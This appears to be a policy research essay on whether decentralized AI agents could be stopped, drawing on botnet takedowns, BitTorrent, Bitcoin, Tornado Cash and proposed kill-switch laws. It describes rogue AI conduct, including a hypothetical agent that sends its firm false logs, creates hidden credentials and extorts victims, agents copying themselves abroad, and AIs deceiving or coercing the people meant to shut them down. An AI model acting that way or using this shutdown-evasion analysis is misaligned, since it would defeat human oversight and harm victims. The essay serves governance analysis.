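Sinkholing disables a botnet because its machines wait for orders. A Sality machine that loses contact with its operator can't begin a new attack. A self-sovereign agent that runs its own open-weight model could keep working after losing contact with other copies, though it could no longer coordinate with them. Sinkholing would do more damage to a pooled model like the one Long proposes, because each host holds only a piece of the model and could not run it without the others.

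Defenders would first have to join the network. Sality accepted any machine that answered correctly, while the training runs for Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B had central checks on contributors. Such checks make it harder for an outsider to mislead the other participants, but a court can give orders to whoever runs them. A system could instead admit anyone who pays a deposit, as Costanza's auction does, but a government could then join by paying the deposit.

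The hosts of a decentralized AI system may also want it to run. Most botnet victims don't know about the malware, so they don't notice when it is disconnected, and few would object to its removal. A paid host would see the income stop and try to reconnect. The Kelihos warrant concerned computers that a criminal was using without their owners' consent. Police would need some other legal basis to interfere with people who had chosen to run lawful software, as many people already do with decentralized protocols. But a willing host, unlike an unaware victim, can respond to a warning or a new law.

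Defenders had time to act against Sality because the botnet barely changed. Its operator never fixed the protocol because an updated version of the virus would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, splitting the network. "Every weakness in that protocol is permanent," CrowdStrike writes. Claims Journal's *US Busts Russian Cyber Operation in Dozens of Countries* (2023) reports that Snake's makers revised it several times to avoid a shutdown, but the FBI eventually shut it down. Investigators spent years on Sality and Snake, whereas an AI system that could find and repair its own flaws might do so in hours. Updates can also be a weakness if they depend on a key that someone else can obtain, as Mozi's operators discovered. An agent that wrote its own updates might not have such a key.

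AI should be easier to stop than these botnets, mainly because it needs more computing power. Sality ran on ordinary PCs and Mozi on routers, but the 27-billion-parameter model that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 54 gigabytes, more than the memory of most home computers. It is also expensive to run. At Air and colleagues' prices, EggJagger's known thefts of about $19,000 a year would rent one or two suitable machines, whereas Sality's operator had 15,000 ordinary ones for almost nothing. This advantage will shrink if smaller models become able to do the same work.

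An AI system could also control a botnet without putting a model on every machine, by using small programs like the one OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers. Such programs can run on almost any computer and are hard to find. But the model that sends them instructions still needs powerful computers, and shutting those down would leave the infected machines without instructions, as happened to Rustock's machines after Microsoft removed the botnet's servers.

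## Why do some decentralized protocols survive attempts to stop them?

Decentralized protocols tend to survive if people want to run them and no single company can break them by withdrawing. A protocol is a shared set of rules that lets computers with different owners work together. Unlike botnet victims, people who share files or run blockchains have chosen to take part, so they can repair a network after an attack or move it to another country. A protocol can survive but still lose most of its users, as Tornado Cash did after the US government imposed sanctions on it. Many other supposedly decentralized systems do have an off switch that people have used.

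### Napster and BitTorrent

Users of Napster, a music-sharing service launched in 1999, kept songs on their own computers and downloaded them from one another rather than from Napster. But to find a song, a user's program had to search an index on Napster's servers, which listed what everyone online was offering. Record companies sued, and in 2001 a US court ordered Napster to block copyrighted songs. Its filters let some through, so in July the judge told the company to stay offline until the filters blocked them all. About 26 million people had used Napster that February. They still had the songs on their computers, but without the index they couldn't find one another.

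BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in the same month, splits a file into pieces that downloaders pass on to each other. At first it also relied on central servers: websites listed the available files, and servers called trackers told each user who else had a given file. In 2005 developers added a way to find files' owners without trackers. Every file has an identifying number calculated from its contents, and every computer has a random one. The computers whose numbers are closest to the file's number keep a list of who has it. A program looking for the file asks the computers it knows for others with closer numbers, then asks those, and so on. If each round halves the distance, a search among ten million computers takes about 24 rounds. Users regularly announce which files they have, so other computers take over a list when its keepers go offline. Because the lists are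 spread across users' computers, there is no central index for a court to close.

The police could still close the websites. In May 2006 they seized the servers of the best known, a Swedish site called The Pirate Bay, but it was back within three days. Another raid, in December 2014, kept it offline for about seven weeks. The site was easy to restart because it held little data. In 2012 a user fitted links to its whole catalogue, about 1.6 million downloads, into a 90-megabyte file, roughly the size of one music album.

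People also use BitTorrent to share AI models. In March 2023, someone used it to leak the parameters of LLaMA, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove their copies, but no company controlled the BitTorrent copies.

Competition from legal services may have hurt BitTorrent more than the raids did. Sandvine, a network-equipment company, estimated that BitTorrent made up 52% of North American upload traffic in 2011 and 27% in 2015. Part of the drop reflects growth in other kinds of traffic, but by 2015 people could also stream films and music cheaply.

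### Bitcoin after China's mining ban

Bitcoin's miners compete to add the next block of transactions by solving a computing puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. In May 2021 about 44% of the world's mining power was in China, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. On 21 May the Chinese government announced a crackdown, and provinces began ordering mines to close. By early July Bitcoin's total computing power had fallen by about half, but it was back at its old level in December.

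Bitcoin recovered partly because its software pays the remaining miners more when others leave. It aims for one block every ten minutes and adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle after every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. If half the computing power disappears, blocks take 20 minutes each, and the next adjustment can be up to four weeks away. The software then makes the puzzle easier until blocks arrive every ten minutes again. The reward for each block stays the same, but half as many machines share it, so each earns about twice as many bitcoins. In July 2021, after China's ban, the software cut the difficulty by 28%, the largest reduction in Bitcoin's history, and miners in other countries earned more as a result. Long's pooled model could respond in the same way if it divided a fixed reward among its hosts.

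Many miners shipped their machines abroad. Between April and August 2021, the United States' share of mining power rose from 17% to 35%, and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. Kazakhstan then ran short of electricity and restricted its miners. Its share had fallen to 13% by January 2022.

Other miners probably stayed in China and hid. The Cambridge researchers put China's share of Bitcoin mining at zero in July and August 2021, but at 22% in September. They estimate locations from internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so the zero was probably never accurate. Even a government with China's powers had trouble reaching every host in the country. It also didn't try to stop mining elsewhere, so we can't tell from this episode how a ban by most of the countries where mining is profitable would affect Bitcoin.

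### How sanctions affected Tornado Cash

A Tornado Cash user hides where cryptocurrency came from by depositing a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, in a smart contract called a pool, along with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can later withdraw the same amount to a different account. An observer could easily match the withdrawal to the deposit if only one person used the pool, but thousands of users make this very hard. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the US appeals judge Don Willett describes how the developers launched the service in 2019 and gave up control of the pools a year later. More than 1,100 people took part in the ceremony that ended the developers' control, and at least 20 contracts became permanently unchangeable.

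On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, which barred Americans from using it. The Treasury said in *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) that more than $7 billion had been laundered through it, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group. The $7 billion probably includes a lot of legitimate money. A Dutch court later traced between $1.2 billion and $2.2 billion to thefts, though it did not rule out other criminal sources.

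*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that transaction volume on Tornado Cash dropped by about 72% and stayed low. The contracts worked as before, but the project's website went offline, GitHub removed the code for a time, and companies that connect digital wallets to Ethereum stopped passing on Tornado Cash transactions. People with enough technical skill could still use the contracts without these services.

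The pools also remained useful for hiding money. Brownworth and colleagues found that the total held in them eventually rose above its pre-sanctions level, except in the pool for the largest deposits. Fewer people were putting money in, but even fewer were taking it out, so the remaining users could still hide among many others.

### Could Ethereum's operators have blocked it?

Companies called builders assemble Ethereum's transactions into blocks, and a randomly selected proposer chooses which builder's block to add. Builders can leave out Tornado Cash transactions, and proposers can avoid builders who include them. But this causes long delays only if nearly every block excludes the transactions. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if a fraction *p* of blocks exclude a transaction, the average wait is 12 ÷ (1 − *p*) seconds. That is two minutes if 90% of blocks exclude it, and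 20 minutes if 99% do. The study cites earlier research that found actual delays of only seconds.

Brownworth and colleagues nevertheless consider Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile. In August 2023 a US court upheld the sanctions on Tornado Cash, and several large builders began leaving out its transactions. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still contained them. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) reports that the two largest proposers, who together added about 40% of all Ethereum blocks, got nearly all of their blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions from a single builder, Titan. These blocks paid 15% to 23% less in fees, so those who included the transactions were not doing it for money. The researchers infer that a few large companies objected to censorship on principle.

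If those companies had changed their minds, Tornado Cash would have become slower, but the formula suggests that it would have stayed usable even if only 1% of blocks had included its transactions. Blocking it completely would have required most of the network to reject any block containing its transactions, including other proposers' blocks. Brownworth and colleagues saw no apparent effort to do that, but did not study the question in detail.

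### The contracts and their developers in court

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over the sanctions. One had used it to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would trace the payment to him. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in the users' favour. The law allowed the Treasury to block foreign "property", and Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own. He concluded that nobody owned the pools because nobody could alter them or exclude anyone from them. He added that the sanctions had not prevented the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money, and that Congress might want to update the law.

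The ruling does not protect every smart contract. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many DAOs keep some control over their services, so the court's reasoning would probably not apply to them. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the ability to upgrade a contract may expose it to sanctions. Sanctions law therefore gives developers another reason to give up control of their contracts.

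On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list (OFAC, 2025) but kept one of the developers, Roman Semenov, on it.

The authorities had more success against the developers than against the contracts. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He said the design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The judges replied that he should have built in a way to act against abuse, according to the District Court of Oost-Brabant's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*. The Dutch court therefore held against Pertsev the same lack of control that had protected the contracts in the American case.

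Pertsev left custody in early 2025 to work on his appeal, for which the court had set no date by mid-2026. In *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, published by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him, his lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether someone should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with code that nobody can change. Her objection is weaker for Pertsev than for a developer who released a contract and then left, because the court found that he kept developing the service until his arrest while knowing that criminals used it.

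In the United States, a jury convicted Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reports in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that Storm and his co-founders made more than $12 million and paid for infrastructure the service needed. Prosecutors can therefore prosecute people who run a business around an unalterable contract, and may deter others from releasing another, but de Boer said in 2026 that people were still using Tornado Cash.

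### How Ethereum reversed a theft

The clearest case so far of a decentralized system correcting itself came in 2016, when Ethereum's users reversed a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund was a smart contract in which thousands of people had invested about $150 million in ether, roughly 14% of all ether. When an investor withdrew money, a flaw in the code made the contract send the ether before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June a thief used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the balance changed. The thief took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

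The DAO's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers first proposed that miners ignore any transaction that would move it. But researchers realized that an attacker could overwhelm the miners with such transactions, which would take work to check but pay no fees. The developers then prepared a hard fork, a change that makes new software incompatible with the old. The new version left the record of earlier transactions intact but moved The DAO's ether into another contract, from which investors could claim refunds.

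Nobody could order people to install the new version. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, over 85% favored the fork, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. The outcome depended more on which software people ran than on the vote. When the fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, miners with about 85% of Ethereum's computing power had adopted it.

Some users kept the old version because they believed nobody should be able to override a contract. On their blockchain, now called Ethereum Classic, the thief kept the money. Within days an exchange began trading its coins, which made them worth mining and may have kept the blockchain from dying out. Ethereum Classic still runs, although it has far fewer miners. In 2019 and 2020 attackers gathered more computing power than all its honest miners had and rewrote parts of its recent history.

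*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites The DAO as evidence that halting even one rogue contract requires a disputed change to the whole network. Conditions in 2016 were also unusually favourable to such a change, because a delay gave people time to respond and many of those deciding had lost money themselves. In 2017, a user accidentally locked more than 500,000 ether in digital wallets made by Parity. Supporters proposed another change to the network to release it, but holders of most of the ether in an informal vote opposed the proposal, and the money stayed locked.

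A fork can change only what is on the blockchain. It could take away an AI agent's funds or disable its contract, but it couldn't delete a copy of the agent from someone's computer.

### Supposedly decentralized systems with a switch

Many smart contracts have an administrator key, which lets its holder change or stop them. In *Not So Immutable* (2022), Mehdi Salehi and colleagues identified 8,225 distinct contracts on Ethereum that somebody could upgrade. About half of them were each controlled by a single account, and another 14% were each controlled by a small group of people who had to sign together.

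Some blockchains can freeze accounts, although Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen". In 2025, security researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit examined 166 blockchains and found that 16 had a built-in way to freeze funds and that 19 more could add one with small changes. In May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, the hosts that approve its transactions, froze about $160 million of it by agreeing to ignore the thief's accounts. They later voted to recover the frozen money.

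Some systems also have an emergency pause. In November 2025 a thief exploited a flaw in Balancer, a trading service made of smart contracts, and took more than $100 million. Balancer's team could pause its newer pools, but the power to pause many of the older ones had expired. The same flaw affected an exchange on Berachain, a smaller blockchain, whose validators halted the entire chain. They installed a fix and restarted it within days, and about $12 million was returned. The halt was fast, but it also stopped every user who had nothing to do with the theft.

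A few hosting companies may hold a similar power without meaning to. The research firm Messari estimated in 2022 that 65% of Ethereum's computers were in data centres and that three companies hosted 69% of those, or about 45% of the total. In November that year the German company Hetzner, whose terms forbade cryptocurrency work, cut off customers running the Solana blockchain, which took validators with about a fifth of Solana's voting weight offline. Solana kept running because it needs only two thirds of its voting weight to continue, but it would have stopped if a second company of similar importance had done the same that day.

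Voting power in DAOs is often highly concentrated. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis studied ten major DAOs in 2022 and found that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the votes. A government might therefore need to persuade or compel only a few people to change a system that nominally has thousands of owners.

Taking over a DAO does not always give an attacker control of its protocol. In May 2023 an attacker persuaded Tornado Cash's DAO to approve a proposal with hidden code that gave the attacker more votes than all the other members combined. The attacker could take tokens that members had deposited for voting, but could not take over the protocol's pools, because the developers had already put them beyond the DAO's control.

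### What predicts survival?

| System | Hosts' reward | Necessary intermediary | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | Free music | Napster's index | Closed |
| BitTorrent | Free files | None since 2005 | Survived, with a smaller share of traffic |
| Bitcoin | New coins and fees | None | Survived, and regained its computing power |
| Tornado Cash | Ethereum's ordinary fees | None | Survived, with about 72% less volume |

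All four systems had people willing to host them, but that wasn't enough to save Napster. The clearest difference is that Napster needed a service that one company controlled. Four cases are too few to prove that this difference matters most, and these four are famous partly because somebody tried hard to stop them. Thousands of cryptocurrencies have died because people lost interest, without any government intervening.

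Income can attract new hosts to replace those who leave, but it is not essential, since BitTorrent survives on volunteers. Bitcoin needed income more than BitTorrent did because mining is expensive. A large AI model would probably need it for the same reason.

A system that is easy to restart can survive a complete interruption. The Pirate Bay needed only a small catalogue and a new server to come back online. Hu and Fangting point out that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent on a blockchain, even decades later, by adding money to its wallet. This assumes that a suitable model is still available, as well as a host with much more powerful hardware than a file-sharing site needs.

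Many current AI agents resemble Napster more than Tornado Cash because they depend on a central intermediary. Strangers host Costanza and a contract holds its money, but it needs Google's machines, just as Napster's users needed its index. Where no such intermediary exists, Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the edges of the system, where websites can remove an agent from their listings, issuers of dollar-backed tokens can freeze its money, and data suppliers can refuse to serve it. The sanctions on Tornado Cash worked mostly this way, by making it harder for ordinary users to reach.

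How much such measures help depends on the harm. Tornado Cash hides stolen money among other people's deposits, so it becomes less useful to thieves if enough honest users withdraw theirs. An AI agent that breaks into computers doesn't depend on honest users in this way. Removing 72% of its copies would reduce the damage, but each remaining copy would be as dangerous as before.

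## What could governments and companies do to stop such a system?

Governments and companies could probably stop a decentralized AI system only piece by piece, by getting hosts, payment services and network operators to cut it off. They have no reliable way to stop one that has already spread around the world. New shutdown laws may not help much, because most proposals are written for systems run by a company. A government order can work quickly against a system of that kind. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic began taking both offline for everyone the same day.

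### From monitoring to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), describes six increasingly drastic responses to an AI that has escaped its operator's control.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
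| 2. Disconnect it or cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre landlords | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
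| 6. Cut the electricity | Power company, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The analysis covers only what American authorities could do about data centres that run US frontier models. It also assumes that officials can identify the hardware and that the agent can't quickly set itself up elsewhere. Even on this analysis, cutting the power would be unlikely to work if the agent could move faster than officials could find it and issue an order.

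Several steps in shutting down an AI agent could fail even when it has one owner and runs on known hardware. In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring doesn't reveal the attacks. It also creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list to cancel. The model's developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version. A decentralized agent would be harder to stop because it would have many more hosts, and somebody would have to find each one.

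Having several steps makes a shutdown look more dependable than it is. If each of the first five had an independent 20% chance of failing, all five would fail only about once in 3,000 cases. But the failures may have a common cause. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could deceive or coerce the people responsible for stopping it, or tamper with the computers that carry out their orders.

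Colgan and colleagues call cutting the electricity "at best a weak backstop". No federal or state official could lawfully do it fast enough, and in two recent events data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Many data centres store enough diesel for a day or more. That is long enough for an agent like the one Air and colleagues tested to install a copy of itself, which took less than an hour. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts.

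### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI spreading across the world and threatening catastrophe.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would create a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Nobody knows how many computers this would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres are well shielded.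 Power grids are more exposed, so people could lose electricity while the AI recovered from backups. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would at least not risk nuclear war. One way is to make the largest network companies withdraw their routes, the announcements that tell other networks where to send data. A government can do this within its own country. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet companies there to go offline, and most of the country's networks were unreachable within an hour. The OECD estimated the direct cost of the five-day shutdown at $90 million. But to shut down the internet worldwide, the US government would need to simultaneously control nearly all the companies that carry traffic between continents, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

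Another target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate its root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day because many other computers store copies of their data. An AI might not need the names, since it could use the numerical addresses directly.

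Physically disconnecting the internet would be slower still. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points, along with key groups of undersea cables, would disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables, so some traffic would still get through. Any of these shutdowns would harm hospitals, banks and emergency services. They would also only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each computer, without the internet to coordinate their work.

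Vermeer thinks specialized AI tools are somewhat more promising, though still speculative. One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up their processing power. Another would hunt down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. However, people would need to keep control of the hunter, and the limits needed for this might make it too weak to win.

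There is a small precedent for a program that hunts down other programs. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, which broke into Windows computers to delete a malicious program called Blaster and install Microsoft's security fix. Its traffic then overloaded networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. Welchia could break into the computers that most needed help, but their owners had not agreed to it and could not limit the side effects.

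Before using any of these measures, a government would have to work out what was attacking it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council's top committee during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Threatening an owner can't deter an agent that nobody controls, and a foreign government might see an attempt to remove the agent from its computers as an attack. Many participants also thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so widely. They wanted faster ways to analyse an attack, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance. The exercise tested people's judgement about an invented crisis, so it can't show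 how well any response would work.

### Narrower chokepoints

Cutting off particular services would do less damage than shutting down the internet. The next table gives rough estimates of how quickly different companies could act once they knew which account, address or certificate to block, though finding that out could take much longer.

| Who can act | How fast | Agent with an unalterable contract | Model with many hosts | Self-copying agent |
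|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosts | Minutes to hours | Can stop the model, but not the contract | Remove rented machines only | Remove rented copies only |
| Chip and TEE makers | Days to weeks | Can stop it if the contract requires their proofs | Little effect unless hosts need the proofs | Little effect on chips already sold |
| Token issuers and exchanges | Minutes to days | Can freeze some kinds of money | Can reduce hosts' income | Can stop some copies from paying rent |
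| Model providers | Seconds to minutes | Can stop it if it uses their model | No effect if hosts hold the model | Stop copies that use their model |
| Network operators | Hours to days | Can delay it | Can separate hosts from each other | Can slow its spread |

Cloud companies are the most useful of these for now, because few people own hardware that can run a large model. They can close an account without going to court if the customer has broken their terms. Their main difficulty is telling a rogue agent from an ordinary customer, especially if a TEE hides the program. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. That would make it harder for an agent to rent machines under a false name, but not to use accounts stolen from real customers or machines it had broken into.

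Chip makers have less control over hardware they have already sold. If Intel stopped vouching for its processors, an agent like Costanza would not be affected until its contract checked for cancelled certificates. An agent that simply copies itself from one machine to another doesn't need these certificates, so it would keep running. Governments can also restrict the sale of new chips, but this would take years to affect the number of machines that could host an agent.

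Freezing money works best against an agent that needs to pay for something soon. A copy that had paid a month's rent in advance could run for the rest of the month, and one on a stolen computer would have no rent to pay. Some currencies are also harder to freeze than others. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, mostly in ether, which has no issuer who can freeze it. Companies and other exchanges froze about $43 million within a day, roughly 3% of what was stolen. If a model runs on many paid hosts, exchanges could instead refuse to trade the token the hosts are paid in. Some hosts would then leave, but those who wanted the model for their own use might stay.

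Model providers can act fastest, since they can refuse an agent's next request. But an agent that lost its provider might switch to a weaker open-weight model, which would make it less capable without stopping it.

Network operators might not be able to stop a pooled model by cutting the connections between two regions, even though its hosts must exchange data to produce each word. In the earlier example of 500 hosts, with ten for each of 50 pieces, each region would have about a 95% chance of still having every piece if each host were equally likely to be in either region. The cut could therefore leave two working models. To stop the model, operators would have to block individual hosts, which could disguise their traffic or connect through other countries.

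### Which copies do shutdown laws cover?

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to be able to shut them down. *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) describes a backlash in Silicon Valley, partly over claims that the bill would prevent companies such as Meta from offering open-source models. Legislators then limited the shutdown requirement to models and modified versions under the developer's control, which would have exempted copies that other people had downloaded. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

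Lieu and Moran's federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a similar gap. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, but the bill covers a company only if it offers an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar means, it earns at least $500 million a year from the system, and the system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. Costanza, Covenant-72B and a stranger's copy of an open-weight model would fall outside these limits. The Secretary of Homeland Security could revise the definitions each year and would have to consider how developers make their models' weights available, but broader definitions would still not give a developer control over other people's copies.

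The bill also requires a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights. This would help investigators, but the order would then pause the model rather than destroy it. The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which Lieu's office cites as a reason for the bill, began during a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it wasn't an incident. The government could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents had broken out.

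Two other House bills followed in September 2026, according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop standards for controlling AI agents. Standards could help hosts recognize an agent but would not by themselves stop copies whose owners ignored the standards. Representative Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act nine days later.

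The only government shutdown in this group that took effect relied on export law. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The letter worked because users reached the models through Anthropic. American export rules generally don't apply to software that is already public, so a similar letter would do little to stop an open-weight model.

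British proposals have focused on data centres. An amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, published by the campaign group ControlAI in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would let ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. Ministers could use this power against an open-weight copy or one host's piece of a pooled model in a British data centre, whoever had developed it, but not against a home computer or a machine abroad. IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The government opposed the idea, saying that it "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

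Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires some smart contracts to include a way to stop or interrupt them. It covers only contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, and it places the duty on the seller or on a professional who deploys them for others. It would not normally cover a contract that only holds an AI agent's money. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the requirement. Even if the EU extended the requirement to AI agents, it could not add a switch to contracts that nobody can change.

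### Who receives the order?

A US court order generally binds the people named in the case and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey it. If an AI system has no operator, a court must find someone else connected to it, such as its developer, its hosts or the people who vote on its rules.

American courts have allowed lawsuits against DAOs and the people who govern them. In 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading service. The DAO had no office, so the commission delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on its website and a post in its online forum. The judge also made the commission serve the two founders, who held tokens. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close. In 2024 another California judge allowed an investor to sue three investment firms as partners in Lido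 DAO, which they had helped to govern. Voting on a system's rules can therefore make people legally responsible for it, which gives them a reason to help stop it. But if nobody can vote to change a contract, courts have no such members to hold responsible.

Victims may also struggle to find someone to sue for compensation. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so people can claim for some harm caused by faulty software without proving negligence. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a business. If an agent built from such software harmed someone, the victim might have a claim against a company that sold the agent, but an anonymous developer who released it for free would be hard to identify and even harder to sue.

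Any order takes longer when it has to cross a border. In Air and colleagues' test, a model copied itself through four countries in less than three hours. A group that reviewed US surveillance for President Obama found in 2013 that American authorities took about ten months on average to answer other countries' formal requests for evidence. Police can move faster if they have already agreed to work together, as they had before the Sality takedown. But a host in a country that refuses to cooperate may never receive an order.

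Governments can try to regulate foreign companies directly. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that a clause the British government proposed in October would give it broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. This approach works mainly on the companies that are already easiest to find, because a company with British customers would have something to lose by refusing inspection, while an anonymous host abroad would not.

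### The case against a strong switch

Anyone with the power to stop AI systems quickly could also stop a harmless one by mistake. Suppose a government monitors 10,000 AI systems, one of which is out of control. If its detector catches 99% of rogue systems and wrongly flags one harmless system in 1,000, an official who shut down every flagged system would stop about ten harmless systems for each rogue one. People also disagree about what should count as an emergency. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for an emergency response.

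Mistakes do more damage when one party can affect many machines at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The computers' owners had given CrowdStrike permission to update them. A worldwide AI off switch would need similar access to far more machines, including many whose owners objected to it.

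A government could also abuse the power. Lieu and Moran's bill defines loss of control to include any case in which a covered system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, with no minimum amount of harm. An official could use this definition to act against a company for political reasons. The action would have to be proportionate, and the company could ask the official to reconsider and then appeal to a federal court, but the request to reconsider would not suspend the order. There is already some reason to worry about secrecy, because the government had not published its June order to Anthropic when lawyers discussed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lieu responds that a specific law would be better than officials improvising with export rules.

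Attackers might also get control of the switch. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips that foreign customers trust, but Vermeer makes a similar point about his own proposal. He suggests that digital vermin should ideally have a kill switch so that people can remove them afterwards, but notes that the rogue AI might find and use it. If a switch covered hospitals or power stations, an attacker could shut down their computers by sending a convincing order, without having to run anything on them.

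Stopping an AI system can also harm the people who rely on it. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable and Mythos for nearly three weeks in June, whatever they were using them for. McEachran advises organizations to plan for a sudden shutdown. Lieu and Moran's bill would have regulators consider moving essential work to a backup or an older version of the model, which would help only if one were ready. Such a move is harder to arrange for a decentralized system because no operator knows who all the users are.

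Finally, strong government powers over AI companies could encourage some users to move to systems that have no operator. A business that feared losing its AI overnight might run an open-weight model on its own machines. This would be a sensible precaution, but if many businesses did it, governments could easily shut down fewer copies. The effect is probably small while the best models are available only from companies, and would grow if open-weight models caught up.

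Narrower powers would reduce these risks. A judge could limit the scope and length of an order against an AI system, as with the 14-day Kelihos warrant, and name the services that hosts must keep running. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should order a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out. Data-centre operators and officials could find many of the practical problems by rehearsing a shutdown. They could first check whether the backup generators would start automatically.

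## What would corrigibility mean for a system with no central operator?

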